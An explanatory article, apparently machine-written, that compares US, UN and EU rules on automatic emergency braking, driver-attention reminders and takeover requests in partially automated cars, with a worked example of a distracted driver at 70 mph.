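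Several companies proposed letting the car touch the target at low speed, as the UN rule does. Mitsubishi argued that a 10 km/h (6 mph) impact is about as safe as none. But this would have given the software almost no extra time. When braking at 0.7 g, a car that may hit the target at 10 km/h can start braking only half a metre later than one that must stop, and a car travelling at 50 mph covers that distance in about a fortieth of a second. The suppliers' association MEMA wanted to require only a reduction in speed above 25 mph. At 50 mph, letting the car hit the target at half its original speed would give the software about 0.4 seconds more to confirm what it had detected, but the car would crash at 25 mph.

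NHTSA said it did not expect false activation in well-designed systems, and that it should not lower the standard to suit poor performers. It offered two kinds of evidence:

- Owner's manuals showed that many cars already had emergency braking at speeds above the tested range. A 2023 Hyundai Palisade's worked at up to 124 mph.
- A 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid avoided a stopped target in every daytime run at up to 50 mph. It had trouble only when the vehicle ahead braked sharply at 50 mph from 12 metres away, touching it in three of five runs at no more than about 3 mph.

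This is good evidence that cars can avoid the collisions, but it leaves out false braking, as did the track tests of Volvo's brakes. To answer the manufacturers, NHTSA would have needed the Corolla's rate of false braking over millions of miles of ordinary driving.

NHTSA's cost estimate also leaves out false alarms. The agency expects the standard to prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. That cost covers only software and extra sensors, not needless alerts or rear-end collisions caused by false braking. The benefits are large enough that false braking would have to be very common to outweigh them, but a designer can't use the calculation to choose between two thresholds.

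The agency guards against false braking mainly after cars are sold, so drivers will experience any false braking before the agency can respond. It plans to monitor complaints and treats false activation as a potential safety defect, for which the manufacturer is responsible.

### Changes since the standard was adopted

In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of several petitions against the standard. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the requirements for the warning's sound and symbol and corrected an error in a test with a partly hidden pedestrian. It kept the basic requirement for warning and braking.

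After President Trump ordered a freeze on new regulations on 20 January 2025, NHTSA temporarily delayed the effective date of those amendments but not the 2029 deadline.

### UN rules for partial automation

The US standard covers hazard alerts but not attention reminders. UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, covers the reminders. It applies to partial automation ("driver control assistance" in the regulation). Manufacturers must get approval from an authority before selling a car under it, whereas in the United States they certify their own cars.

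UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h (6 mph), these are the latest times at which it must respond:

| Response | Driver looks away | Driver lets go of the wheel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reminder | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
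| Stronger reminder | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Instruction to take control | 13 seconds | – |
| Car starts bringing itself to a stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

The first reminder to hold the wheel may be a silent message, but the reminder to watch the road generally needs a sound or vibration as well. If the car has to begin an automatic stop more than once, the system must stay off until the car is next started.

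These limits are far stricter than Tesla's early ones, which allowed several minutes without hands on the wheel. With the extra five seconds, a driver who is watching the road gets fewer nuisance reminders.

The regulation lets a car count the driver as attentive again after a look at the road of as little as 0.2 seconds, the length of the San Antonio driver's last look before his Ford hit a stopped car. It also requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated glances away, such as demanding a longer look at the road, but sets no numerical requirements for that strategy. Two approved cars could therefore treat the same driver quite differently.

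The regulation also lets a car delay or withhold one attention warning while another is active, which prevents two sounds from competing. But partial automation may not suppress emergency braking, which every approved car must have. Uber's Volvo in Tempe had its emergency braking switched off whenever the automation took over, which would break that rule in a customer's car.

The wording is weaker on impaired sensors. The system must be able to detect a blocked sensor, but it only has to "aim to" detect when it has reached the limits of the conditions it was designed for. If it can't detect one of those limits, the manufacturer must persuade the approval authority that this is safe. The system must give at least a visual signal for a failure, so a silent message like the one Tesla adopted for degraded cameras could be enough.

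Later amendments loosen some of the demands on drivers. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere. When their hands are off the wheel, the car depends more heavily on its camera to detect whether they are paying attention. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, described the technology as risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

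*UN R171* (2026), a summary by the vehicle-rule tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, describes a March 2026 draft that would also change the criteria for visual attention and address when a car may withhold requests to put hands on the wheel on "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs also recorded that delegates were still proposing changes to the larger package of amendments that June.

### Takeover requests

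UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives and the person may stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over. The first version, from 2021, allowed this at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). An amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph).

If the car knows that it will have to stop driving, for example because the motorway is about to end, its takeover request must come early enough for the car to stop by itself before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem. It then goes through these steps:

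1. The car asks the driver to take over and keeps driving.
2. Within four seconds, the request becomes more insistent and includes a vibration or other physical signal.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts to slow to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It can start at once after a severe failure.
4. While stopping, it turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

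At 81 mph, a car that keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels about 520 metres before it stops. The request for a planned handover would therefore have to come at least half a kilometre ahead, to give a person reading a book the time they need to understand the road again.

Ten seconds to take over is no help to a driver when the car detects an obstacle 100 metres away. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle in its lane, at any speed at which the system operates.

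### The EU distraction warning and Euro NCAP

The European Union also requires a distraction warning in cars without any automation. Its rule, Commission Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, has applied to new models since July 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. The car must warn a driver who keeps looking down, roughly towards the lap or the lower dashboard, for too long:

- 6 seconds at speeds from 20 to 50 km/h (12 to 31 mph)
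- 3.5 seconds at higher speeds

The time limits and the choice of area both help to prevent needless warnings. A driver who checks a mirror or looks sideways at a junction is not looking down, and a slow car covers less ground during a long glance. However, the rule may not require a warning when a driver stares at a screen mounted high on the dashboard, because the driver's gaze may fall outside the specified area.

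Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but manufacturers want high star ratings. Its three-second limit on looking away is slightly stricter than the EU's. In response to complaints that driver assistance is intrusive, the 2026 protocols add drives on real roads to the track tests. Testers need ordinary driving to find out whether a lane system that reacts to a drifting car on a track also gives careful drivers unnecessary warnings.

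The protocols also give credit for linking the driver-monitoring camera to the other safety systems, so that collision warnings can come earlier when the driver is distracted. This is a better way to reduce irritation than raising the warning threshold for all drivers, if the camera measures attention correctly. In the Philadelphia crash involving a Ford, the camera classified a driver who was probably looking at her phone as attentive, so a linked system would have treated her as needing less warning.

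### Five seconds at 70 mph

Suppose a driver using partial automation at 70 mph looks down at a phone for five seconds. At that moment, a stationary car is in the lane 200 metres ahead, and the cruise control does not react to it. The driver travels 156 metres before looking up.

Assume that the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to an alert and then brakes at 1 g. They need about 97 metres to stop, so an alert must come within 3.3 seconds of looking down. The table shows what happens if the required attention reminder comes at the last permitted moment and nothing else intervenes:

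| Rule | Latest reminder | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euro NCAP (voluntary) | 3 seconds | Stops 9 metres short |
| EU distraction rule | 3.5 seconds | Hits the car at 25 mph |
| UN Regulation 171 | 5 seconds | Hits the car at 70 mph |
| US federal standards | None required | Hits the car at 70 mph |

The example uses 200 metres because the rules lead to different outcomes at that distance. If the stopped car had been 150 metres away, even the three-second reminder would have led to a crash at 63 mph. All these timers start when the driver looks away, regardless of what is on the road, so whether a reminder comes in time depends partly on luck.

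Only a hazard alert depends on the stopped car itself, and the US standard is the one that requires it at 70 mph. From September 2029, new cars must sound a collision warning and brake when a crash with the vehicle ahead is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph. But the fastest track test is below 70 mph, so no test sets when the warning must come at that speed. If a car travelling at 70 mph warned and began braking at 0.7 g from 37 metres, as in NHTSA's example, it would hit the stopped car at about 49 mph.

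NHTSA's rating tests are stricter about when the warning comes. In some of them, a robot presses the brake about one second after the warning, and the car must stop from up to 62 mph without hitting the target. At 62 mph, the warning has to come about 70 metres before the target, even with nearly ideal braking. A manufacturer that wants a good rating will probably have its cars warn at least that early at 70 mph, but it doesn't have to.

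The requirement is less certain at night. The standard requires cars to warn and brake in the environmental conditions specified for its tests, and the tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight. Both fatal Ford crashes happened after dark. In NHTSA's 2023 tests, most of the cars did about as well in darkness as in daylight, which suggests that the agency could have included night tests.

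In Europe, the rules may not require a car to alert the driver to a hazard. UN Regulation 171 requires the car to aim to avoid a collision if it detects a risk of one, but sets no time for warning the driver. It also requires emergency braking that meets Regulation 152, which originally required the braking to work only at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph). Many cars exceed the minimum requirements.

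The US has no federal rule on attention reminders, which is why the NTSB asked NHTSA for one after the Ford crashes. The emergency braking standard does not cover cruise control, so a manufacturer may keep a cut-off like Ford's.

With a system approved under Regulation 157, the same driver would be allowed to look away for five seconds, and the system would not have to issue a reminder. The car itself would have to stop for the stationary vehicle.
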